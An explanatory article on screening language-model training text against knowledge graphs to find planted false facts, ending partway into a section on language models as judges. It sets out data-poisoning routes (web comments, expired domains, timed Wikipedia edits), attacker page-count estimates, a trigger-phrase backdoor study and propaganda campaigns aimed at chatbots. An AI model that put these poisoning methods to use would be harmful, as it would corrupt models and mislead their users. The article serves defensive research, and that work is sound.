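# Checking Language Model Training Data Against Knowledge Graphs to Find Planted Falsehoods

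## Knowledge graphs and false facts in training text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn facts from collections of text that nobody has read in full, so anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of slipping false statements into them. One proposed defence is to check the training text against a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which named relations join entities such as people, places and drugs. Software extracts factual statements from the text, compares them with the graph and flags those that conflict with it.

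Researchers have tested the parts of such a check, but mostly on finished models' answers to questions. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no published run over a full pretraining corpus, the text used in a model's first and longest phase of training. Good results on answers may not carry over to web text, which is often long, ungrammatical or off topic, unlike a model's answer to a medical question.

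### How a training corpus comes together

A training corpus is the text from which a language model learns. For large models, most of it comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, gives document counts for nearly every stage of preparing this text. The builders started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the readable text, which came to 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove pages that were from blocklisted addresses, too short or too long, full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of exact copies, near-copies and long repeated passages, reduced the number to 9.7 billion. Finally, the builders ran two small classifiers, one for topic and one for quality, and used the scores to choose which documents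 to keep and which to repeat. The final mix contained about 3.15 billion web documents.

No step in that sequence checks whether a sentence is true. The quality classifier comes closest, but it learned to tell chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from Reddit, which served as good examples, from a sample of ordinary web text, which served as bad ones. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, so a clear explanation of something false can also score high. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining, not as a property of the document itself. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) states that its pipeline does not verify the factual correctness of the text it keeps.

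A change in style alone can get a page past these filters. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents to look like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. They ran three widely used quality classifiers on both versions. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents were rejected in their original form but accepted after the rewrite.

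Deliberately wrong material can also pass the filters used to curate training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that website owners deploy against AI crawlers, including Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with errors in it. Fabricated facts, misused interfaces or broken logic appeared in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. The study also covered tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the survival rate of tarpit text from 16.4% to 91.9%. Code and filler differ from false prose about medicine or history, but there is no obvious reason why fluent false prose would be filtered out more often.

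Some recent pipelines have a model rate the accuracy of documents. In *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), several large models rated sample documents on criteria that included factual accuracy, and a much smaller model learned to imitate those ratings so that it could score the rest. CORTEX also builds what it calls a graph, but that graph sorts documents by topic and holds no facts to check against. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, trained its quality classifier on ratings in which accuracy was one of several criteria. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) went further and had a model count the incorrect factual claims in each document, though only for a subset of its pool. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) selected "factual" documents using classifiers that imitate a larger model's labels.

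All of these rely on what some earlier model learned from similar web text. If that model also learned the planted falsehood, it will tend to rate it as correct. Human experts could in principle do better, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of whole datasets impractical and prohibitively expensive. A knowledge graph is attractive because it is a record outside the model that a machine can still read quickly.

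### Planted text, honest mistakes and poisoned retrieval

Data poisoning means placing content in a training corpus to change how the trained model behaves. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who want a model to repeat particular claims or recommendations to its users from attackers who want to damage the model, for instance by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense. Factual manipulation is data poisoning that plants false statements about the world. A knowledge graph can help only with this kind of poisoning, because a string of gibberish that triggers bad behaviour contains no fact to look up.

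An attacker can plant text without access to the developer's systems, for example by posting comments under other people's web pages, the route Graf and colleagues considered. For a comment to reach the training data, the page has to accept comments (3.4% of sampled pages carried them), the comment has to come through text extraction (71.9% did, in simulation), and the page has to survive the filters (5.5%). Multiplying these rates gives an inclusion rate of about 0.13% of crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. Controlled experiments, including theirs, show that trace amounts of planted text can shift which statements a model is more likely to produce.

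Finding a false statement does not by itself show that someone planted it, because an honest error can have the same wording as a planted one and differ only in why it was written. Honest errors are also common. For *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model sorted 10,000 real documents and marked 1.81% as containing a factual error, 66.74% as free of errors, and the rest as having no factual content that it could judge. The 1.81% is a rough figure because a model did the marking. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), a study of Japanese text, covers errors in names, numbers and times, and words swapped for their opposites, all of which a saboteur could also use.

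Poisoned retrieval is a separate problem from poisoned training text, though people often confuse the two. Many chatbots search the web or a document store while answering and add what they find to the model's input. An attacker can write a false page for that search to find. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) describes one such attack, PoisonedRAG, whose documents are designed to come up for specific queries. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the trouble usually stops once the page is removed from the search index. Poisoned training text puts the falsehood into the weights, so taking the page down doesn't fix a model that has already learned from it.

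*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* makes the same distinction between corruption during training and corruption at the point of use. It describes the second as often more pressing for tools that retrieve documents, though there it focuses more on hidden instructions in retrieved pages than on false facts. A single web page can cause both kinds of corruption. The checks described here are for training text, where there are billions of documents to check but no user is waiting for a reply.

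### Facts as triples

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capitalOf, France), an example from *PretrainRL* (2026). In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) explain that the exact knowledge content of ordinary training text is "notoriously unclear", whereas one can query a graph to check whether it contains a given fact.

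Here is a very small graph about the composer Franz Liszt:

```
Franz Liszt  -- country of citizenship -->  Kingdom of Hungary
Franz Liszt  -- place of birth -->          Raiding
Franz Liszt  -- student of -->              Carl Czerny
Carl Czerny  -- place of birth -->          Vienna
```

The triples form a graph because they share entries. A program can go from Liszt to Czerny to Vienna in two steps. That path shows some connection between Liszt and Vienna, but not that Liszt was born there.

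The citizenship triple comes from Wikidata, a general-purpose graph that volunteers edit. Wikidata stores it as three codes, Q41309, P27 and Q171150, which *Common Corpus* (2025) translates back into words. The same source puts Wikidata at 100 million items and several billion statements. Two other general graphs that come up often are DBpedia, which draws on the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, and YAGO, which combines Wikidata's facts with a stricter set of categories and rules.

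Medicine has its own knowledge graphs. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) merges more than 200 medical vocabularies, and its 2025 edition has over 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts, according to *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025). BIOS, another biomedical graph, was generated largely by algorithm.

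The reference graph is the knowledge graph that a check treats as its authority. The check depends heavily on the graph's coverage, which is the share of true statements in the checked text that the graph contains or implies. A graph may well include Liszt's birthplace and teacher, but it is much less likely to include a critic's opinion of one of his recitals, and web pages about Liszt contain many statements of that kind.

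### One false sentence, six steps

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Franz Liszt, a pupil of Czerny, was born in Vienna."

1. Extract. A language model or a parser turns the sentence into (Liszt, student of, Czerny) and (Liszt, place of birth, Vienna). The usual name for this is claim extraction.
2. Link. Software matches each name to the right entry in the reference graph: Liszt the composer and not his father Adam, Vienna the Austrian capital and not the town in Virginia. This is entity linking, and a wrong match here spoils everything after it.
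3. Look up. A program fetches what the graph holds on Liszt's teachers and his place of birth.
4. Judge. The graph supports the statement about Czerny. It contradicts the statement about Vienna, because it gives Raiding, a person has only one birthplace, and Raiding is not in Vienna. Had the graph held no birthplace for Liszt, the answer would be "unknown".
5. Combine. The page may contain forty statements, and some rule has to turn forty verdicts into one for the page.
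6. Act. The developer deletes the page, cuts or corrects the sentence, sends it to a person, or leaves it in.

Zhou and colleagues built the first five steps for medicine in a system called FAITH. GPT-4o extracts the claims from an answer, and UMLS codes link their entities to the graph, so that "haemoptysis" in the answer matches "Hemoptysis" in the graph. FAITH then finds the shortest path between a claim's two entities, scores how well the relations along it fit the claim, and averages the scores over the whole answer. Averaging makes sense for grading an answer, but it looks like a poor way to find a planted lie, since one false statement among forty hardly changes the average.

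The main tests of FAITH used five language models' answers to questions from four medical datasets. An earlier screen by Alber and colleagues, summarised in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, also used biomedical knowledge graphs to filter model responses. Neither method was tested on a training corpus.

### Missing facts and rare lies

The Liszt sentence is an easy case because a person has only one birthplace, but many medical relations allow any number of right answers. The triple (aspirin, may treat, headache) doesn't rule out another drug treating headaches too, and a planted claim about another drug may simply be absent from the graph.

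A statement absent from the graph can be counted as false (the closed-world reading) or as unknown (the open-world reading). The closed-world reading flags every true statement that the graph happens to lack, so low coverage produces many false alarms. The open-world reading avoids these but cannot catch an invented claim that no entry contradicts. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026), whose experiments use false triples made by swapping one element of a true one, cautions that absence from a graph does not by itself establish that a statement is false. Similarly, FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" if it cannot match the entities, and leaves the claim out of the score. The closed-world reading seems close to unusable for general web text, but it is more defensible in a narrow field with a dense graph.

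A check's recall is the share of false or harmful items that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are false or harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items to be checked that are planted falsehoods.

The precision of a check depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of documents that contain a planted falsehood. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of a million contain one, a base rate of 0.01%. A check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of those documents and about 10,000 of the others, so its precision would be below 1%. On a test set of 500 documents with planted falsehoods and 500 without, the same check would flag 450 of the first group and 5 of the second, for a precision of 99%. Researchers tend to include many false items in their test sets because otherwise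 there would be little to measure, but precision on such a set is almost no guide to precision on a corpus where planted text is rare.

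## What the check has to find

A planted falsehood can be a forty-word comment under a blog post, a fake research article or a copy of a Wikipedia page with a few sentences changed. It will be mixed in with billions of documents that nobody tampered with. The check has to find enough of the planted texts before training to keep the model's answers from changing, but it doesn't have to find them all. How many it has to find depends on how much planted text gets past the existing filters and how much of it a model can train on before its answers change.

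### From web comments to training text

The inclusion rate of about 0.13% for planted comments, given earlier, comes from HALFLIFE, Graf and colleagues' method for estimating what gets through. The first factor in that rate, the 3.4% of pages with comments, comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2025. To measure how much planted text gets through extraction and filtering without spamming real websites, the team replaced existing comments on saved pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Olmo 3. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through. The English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% when the pages had their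 original comments. The difference is small, so the filters seem to reject most of these pages for reasons that have little to do with the planted text.

The team also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds to get more of them past the filters, but the revisions did not significantly increase the share that passed. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

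Suppose an attacker wants 250 planted pages in the final corpus, a number taken from work on a different kind of attack. If the attacker picked pages at random from the crawl, most of which have no comments, they would have to try about 190,000 (250 divided by 0.0013). An attacker who tried only pages with comments could drop the 3.4% from the calculation and would need about 6,300.

The real number may be higher. The 3.4% counts pages where the software detected comments, whether or not a stranger can post one. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the inclusion rate falls to about 0.03% and the number of random pages rises to roughly 820,000. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, so their estimate also doesn't account for posts that moderators and spam filters would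 delete. They give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

The 0.13% is the share of training text that would carry planted text if an attacker tried every page in the crawl, not the share that someone has already poisoned. The base rate for a small campaign would be far lower, at about one in 12.6 million for 250 planted documents among the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix. A check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 225 of the planted documents and over 31 million others.

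*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways besides comments to get false content into training data. One relies on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the content afresh. When the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and change what later users download. Spending $60 on such domains would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images.

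The other route is closer to factual manipulation. Many training corpora take Wikipedia's text from snapshots, which Wikipedia makes on a public schedule, copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can change an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the change even if editors undo it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they ignored bans and limits on editing speed. They told Wikipedia about the problem. They also looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain trick on two image datasets, and found none.

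Advertising does not get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, because the crawler saves each page before the ads load. Graf and colleagues found no text ads in over a million ad slots in the crawl.

A comment or a Wikipedia edit puts one false statement on a page that may otherwise be accurate. An average over the whole page is bad at detecting such a statement.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test whether planted text survives this, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned documents in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the gibberish, which a knowledge graph could not have caught anyway, but leaves most of the fluent claims. The rewritten claims may be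 easier to turn into triples, but Graf and colleagues did not test this.

### How much planted text changes a model

Graf and colleagues then trained models from scratch on web text mixed with small amounts of planted text. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, tiny by commercial standards. The planted texts favoured one company over a competitor: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the team wrote 60 short texts, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. In the test, they checked which of two completions, identical except for the swapped company names, the model gave the higher probability.

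Models without planted text chose the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate. Each dose is the planted text's share of all training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instruction tuning turns a raw model into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations.

| Parameters | Raw model, 0.001% | Raw model, 0.01% | Raw model, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
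|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Planted text at one part in 100,000 was enough to move the largest raw model by 11 points. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. The planted text in these runs was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could filter out fairly easily. When the team dropped the speaker labels, the raw models changed about as much as before, but the effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model disappeared after tuning. The effect on a model a hundred times larger is hard to predict. The planted claims were also mostly matters of preference,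 which a knowledge graph can do little to check.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted claims that were closer to checkable facts. They had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 fake medical articles for less than $100 and mixed them into training text from the Pile, an older public corpus. The articles resembled research papers and contradicted accepted medical practice, for instance on a treatment's uses or risks. The team trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens and 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. People then judged whether the models' completions of short medical prompts could harm a patient.

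In a 4-billion-parameter model, the smallest dose of planted falsehoods that significantly raised the rate of harmful completions was 0.001% of the training tokens. The increase was 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, but scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the change. At an average of 600 tokens per article, that is about 1,700 articles, which would have cost less than $4 to write.

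The team then tried to repair the poisoned models in three ways:

- They put an instruction before each prompt to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers.
- They searched 23 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest to each prompt, and added it to the model's input.
- They trained a model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. This model had received a much larger dose, 0.1%.

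None of these significantly reduced the harmful completions, though this is weaker evidence against them than it sounds. The retrieval test used only about 30 prompts, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The models also hadn't been instruction-tuned, so they were poor at following instructions and using added text. Tuning might have helped here, as it did with Graf and colleagues' models.

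Alber and colleagues also sorted the parts of the Pile by how easily an outsider could add to them. They counted PubMed, court opinions and Wikipedia as stable, and web crawls, forum posts and video subtitles as vulnerable. About 27.4% of the medical concepts came from the vulnerable parts. A developer who can't check everything could start there, although the Wikipedia attack that Carlini and colleagues described is a reason to check some of the stable parts too.

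A language model wrote the planted articles in the form of research papers. A check that does well on such articles could do worse on a rambling forum post that makes the same false claim in half a sentence.

### Where the figure of 250 documents comes from

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data contained 250 such documents, but not when it contained 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of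 the training tokens.

People sometimes repeat this result as if it applied to any kind of information. For example, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model. But the experiment contained no false facts, and there is good reason to expect the result to be different for them. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing counteracts it, while a false statement about aspirin has to compete with every true statement about aspirin.

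The number doesn't apply to all backdoors either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a more complex backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when the planted text made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the corpus. Even the smaller share was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They did find that more training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

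The finding that could matter most for false facts is that success depended on the number of planted documents, while their share of the corpus made little difference. If the same holds for false claims, a larger corpus offers no protection and makes the planted texts rarer, which worsens the base rate.

The figures from Graf and colleagues point in that direction. They trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 709-million-parameter model got about eleven times as much text as the 65-million one. A dose of 0.01% in the larger model and 0.1% in the smaller one therefore each amount to a little under 3 million planted tokens. The effects on the raw models were also close, at 17.6 and 18.6 points. At a tenth of those doses, a little under 300,000 planted tokens each, the effects were 11.1 and 9.5 points. Other pairs of model sizes match less closely, and the runs weren't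 designed for this comparison, so this is only a hint. But a developer would be unwise to assume that a larger corpus dilutes the effect of planted claims.

### Experiments with plain facts

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) worked with facts that a knowledge graph would normally hold, such as the capital of France (Paris or, falsely, Marseille) and the atomic number of gold (79 or, falsely, 78). They further trained already pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts that gave either the right or the wrong answer. The texts imitated news, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries, social media and academic prose. The runs covered 52 items.

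When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched directly from the right answer to the wrong one. The switch tended to come suddenly, after a long stretch of training with no apparent change. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark for common misconceptions, mostly stayed level, but scores on a test of common sense fell sharply.

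These percentages are not comparable with the 0.001% doses above. The further training contained only texts about the chosen facts, so 10% means that one in ten statements about a fact was false. In a real corpus, the nearest equivalent is the ratio of false to true statements about a fact. Ten false pages would be a tiny share of the pages that name the capital of France, but they could be most of the training text about a small-town official. The finding that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones complicates this picture.

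The usual way to test for such damage is to ask the model about the fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts how it uses the fact elsewhere. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per target (for example, that the capital of France is Berlin) and compared them with models trained on the same number of true statements. On direct questions, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

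In a guessing game, each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a choice among eight cities. The falsely trained models chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained ones. False training also led to other wrong choices. Gemma-2-9B chose correctly 61.7% of the time after false training, compared with 88.1% after true training.

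Correcting a model afterwards did not always work. In one set of runs, where the false statements had replaced the true ones, Tian and Rizoiu trained the poisoned models on the true statements until they preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. The models' accuracy in the game was still 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had never been trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. When the training data had included both the false and the true statements, which is closer to a web corpus, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The correction runs used few models and facts, but they are a reason to look for planted text before training instead of relying on correction later.

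Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, which is rare in this research. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and that 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. The posts used a correct number but attached it to the wrong claim.

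After training on 100 passages based on these posts, models said there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. They made this claim in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but wording about arrests for arson led to false arrest claims in 58.3% of responses, while passages with the number 183 and a correct description of the charges led to none. A knowledge-graph check therefore needs to do more than look up the entities and numbers in a sentence, because the relation between them can be false, and claim extraction often simplifies relations.

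### Campaigns already under way

The largest known effort that appears to target language models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project estimates that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year. Its researchers found the sites so awkward for human visitors that they suspected the network was publishing mainly for machines, a tactic they named "LLM grooming". DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network targeted more than eighty countries and regions and relied heavily on machine translation.

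DFRLab also describes how claims from the Pravda sites could enter training text through Wikipedia, where contributors had cited the sites as sources in articles. A developer who blocks every Pravda address would still take in those claims along with Wikipedia.

Much of the content is recycled. Centrum.cz describes an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR of the network's German edition, which published over 800,000 articles in three years. Telegram channels, including some run by Russian state media, made up 80% of its sources. Some of the material was entirely invented, and some of the errors came from bad translation. A check would flag both as false, although only the invented material is deliberately false.

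Other plans involve imitation reference works. The Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The company planned to create Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks under the name Project 2026, to influence what people believe and what chatbots state as fact.

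Bloomberg found three websites with altered Russian-language copies of Wikipedia articles about Armenia, according to United24 Media's summary of the investigation. Glavcom's summary, *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, says the hosting company later blocked them. A German project involved about 200,000 web pages and a monthly target for "training" six AI platforms. The two summaries differ on whether those pages already existed or were still planned. An expert quoted by Glavcom sees the scheme as an indirect way to reach chatbots through search engines.

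An altered copy of a Wikipedia article is hard to find because most of its statements are true and quality classifiers tend to score its style highly. Deduplication might remove the copy, but it could instead remove the original.

### Whether the campaigns have reached training data

The most widely quoted evidence that the Pravda network affects chatbots is an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in more than 33% of cases. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles. A chatbot that cites a particular article has most likely just found it through a web search. The audit shows that false pages reach users, but not that they changed what any model learned in training.

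Later studies place more emphasis on search. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) examined topics that mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. GDI attributes this to chatbots searching for these topics and finding little except sites built to spread the claims.

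The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52% directly rebutted them. Demos also pointed to false pages placed where a chatbot's live search will find them. NDR, by contrast, found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries.

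These rates differ so much partly because the researchers asked different things. GDI chose topics on which it expected chatbots to do badly, and NDR counted only citations. None of the rates measures the share of ordinary conversations that contain a planted claim. The American Sunlight Project tried to estimate something similar for the European Union. It multiplied rough figures for chatbot use, search interest and response rates, and got 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. That estimate does not separate the effects of training from those of search either.

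Researchers could tell the two apart by putting the same questions to a model with web search switched off. They could also include claims that first appeared after the model's training data was collected, which the model could repeat only by finding them online or by guessing. Without such controls, the Pravda network is good evidence that someone is trying to influence chatbots, but weak evidence that falsehoods in any training corpus caused the chatbots' false answers.

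Thinly covered topics are hard for a knowledge-graph check, because a topic with few reliable pages usually has few entries in a general reference graph too. For example, one claim in the Demos study was that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power plants. Even a very large graph is unlikely to contain a fact that contradicts this claim, so under an open-world reading the verdict would be "unknown".

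## Choosing the reference graph

If the reference graph contains nothing about Ukrainian power plants, no later step of the check can catch a false claim about them. If the graph contains a wrong fact, the check may flag true statements that conflict with it and confirm false ones that match it. A developer can compare graphs on six points:

- Coverage of the relations that an attacker is likely to target. Overall size is a poor guide, since a graph can hold a billion facts and none about the side effects of drugs. It would be better to take a few hundred true statements of the relevant kind from the corpus and count how many the graph contains or implies.
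- Accuracy, meaning the share of the graph's facts that are correct.
- Independence from the corpus. If both draw on the same texts, both can contain the same falsehood.
- Protection against tampering, which depends on who can change the graph and how quickly someone notices a bad change.
- Freshness, or how soon the graph reflects changes in the world.
- Treatment of disputes, and in particular whether the graph can hold more than one answer and give a source for each.

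The table compares four well-known graphs and a specialist one. The accuracy figures come from human-checked samples used to test language models in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026). The size of Wikidata comes from *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024). It is smaller than the several billion statements reported in *Common Corpus*, perhaps because the two papers count differently. Yang, Xu and colleagues extracted the specialist graph from research abstracts for *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024).

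| Graph | Source of its facts | Size or sampled accuracy | Main weakness as a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Edits by volunteers and their software | About 1.5 billion statements in 2024 | Anyone can edit it |
| DBpedia | Fact boxes in Wikipedia articles | 85% of 9,344 sampled facts correct (2015 edition) | Shares its source with many training corpora |
| YAGO | Wikidata, with stricter categories and rules | 99% of 1,386 sampled facts correct (older edition) | Depends on Wikidata, and the sample covers only 16 relations |
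| UMLS | More than 200 medical vocabularies | Over 23 million relationships in 2025 | Covers only medicine and biology |
| Yang and colleagues' graph | 3.8 million research abstracts | About 60,000 drugs, diseases and genes | One fake abstract can change it |

UMLS looks like the safest starting point for medical claims because a stranger cannot add to it by posting a web page. Wikidata has the broadest coverage of general facts, but a developer would have to filter it first.

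### Measuring accuracy with human annotators

The standard way to measure a graph's accuracy is to have people check a random sample of its facts. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, describe the usual procedure. Annotators check a small batch, a program works out the share of correct facts and the margin of error, and the cycle repeats until the margin is at most 5 percentage points. For a simple random sample, the margin is roughly

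1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct facts and n is the number of facts checked. The size of the graph does not appear in the formula. If a graph is 85% accurate, about 200 facts are enough, whether it holds a million facts or a billion.

Annotators work faster when several facts concern the same entity, because they only have to identify it once. Marchesin and colleagues allow 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check each fact. Their baseline method therefore picks entities first and then up to three facts about each. On the DBpedia set, this required checking 224 facts, which took about two and a half hours. At $5.71 per fact for each of three experts, the work would cost $3,837.

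The team had four language models guess which facts were true, grouped entities with similar scores, and sampled from each group. This reduced the number of facts people had to check to 195 for DBpedia, and from 116 to 54 for a set of sports facts from a graph called NELL. Only human verdicts count towards the final estimate, so the models' mistakes make the sampling less efficient but do not bias the result.

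A sample of a few hundred facts cannot show that nobody has tampered with a graph. If annotators find no errors in 300 facts, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 230,000 wrong relationships in a graph the size of UMLS. An overall error rate can also hide differences between relations, so a developer worried about false drug claims should sample the treatment and side-effect relations separately. The developer can also damage the graph on purpose and measure how much the check's results worsen, as Zhou and colleagues did with FAITH.

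Ordinary errors in the graph matter too, because they cause false alarms. In the earlier example of a million documents, a false-positive rate of 1% was enough to bury the planted texts. If 15% of the facts a check looks up are wrong, as in the DBpedia sample, far more than 1% of true statements could conflict with the graph, at least for relations that allow only one answer.

### Checking facts against cited sources

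Many Wikidata statements cite a web page, and *ProVe* describes a system that checks whether the page supports the statement. The system extracts the page's text, uses a language model to turn the statement's triple into a sentence, and selects the five passages most relevant to that sentence. Another model classifies each passage as supporting the sentence, refuting it or doing neither, and a classifier combines the five results. The system's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers for 79.4% of references overall, and for 87.5% of those that stated the fact explicitly in ordinary prose.

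Adam and Kliegr's workflow can also check statements without a reference. It searches the web for the triple, excluding Wikipedia, and asks a language model whether any paragraph in the results proves the statement, with instructions to rely only on the paragraph. Adam and Kliegr tested this last step with Llama 3 70B on 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of false ones. Of the statements the model confirmed, 88% were true, but it confirmed only 44% of the true ones. A failure to find support is therefore weak evidence that a statement is false.

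Both methods test whether a source supports a statement, but the source may be wrong. In one of Adam and Kliegr's examples, the evidence that the Czech president Václav Havel won the Concordia Prize comes from an astrology site's page about his birth chart. The site may well have copied its list of awards from Wikidata, in which case the search has found Wikidata's own claim again. A statement that cited an article from the Pravda network would also pass if the article made the same claim.

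### Language models as judges

A cheaper approach is to ask a language model whether each fact is true. Shami and colleagues built a benchmark called FactCheck to test how well this works. It has 13,530 facts in three sets: the DBpedia and YAGO samples from the table above, and 2,800 facts from an older set called FactBench. FactBench contains correct facts from two general graphs and false facts made by altering some of the correct ones.

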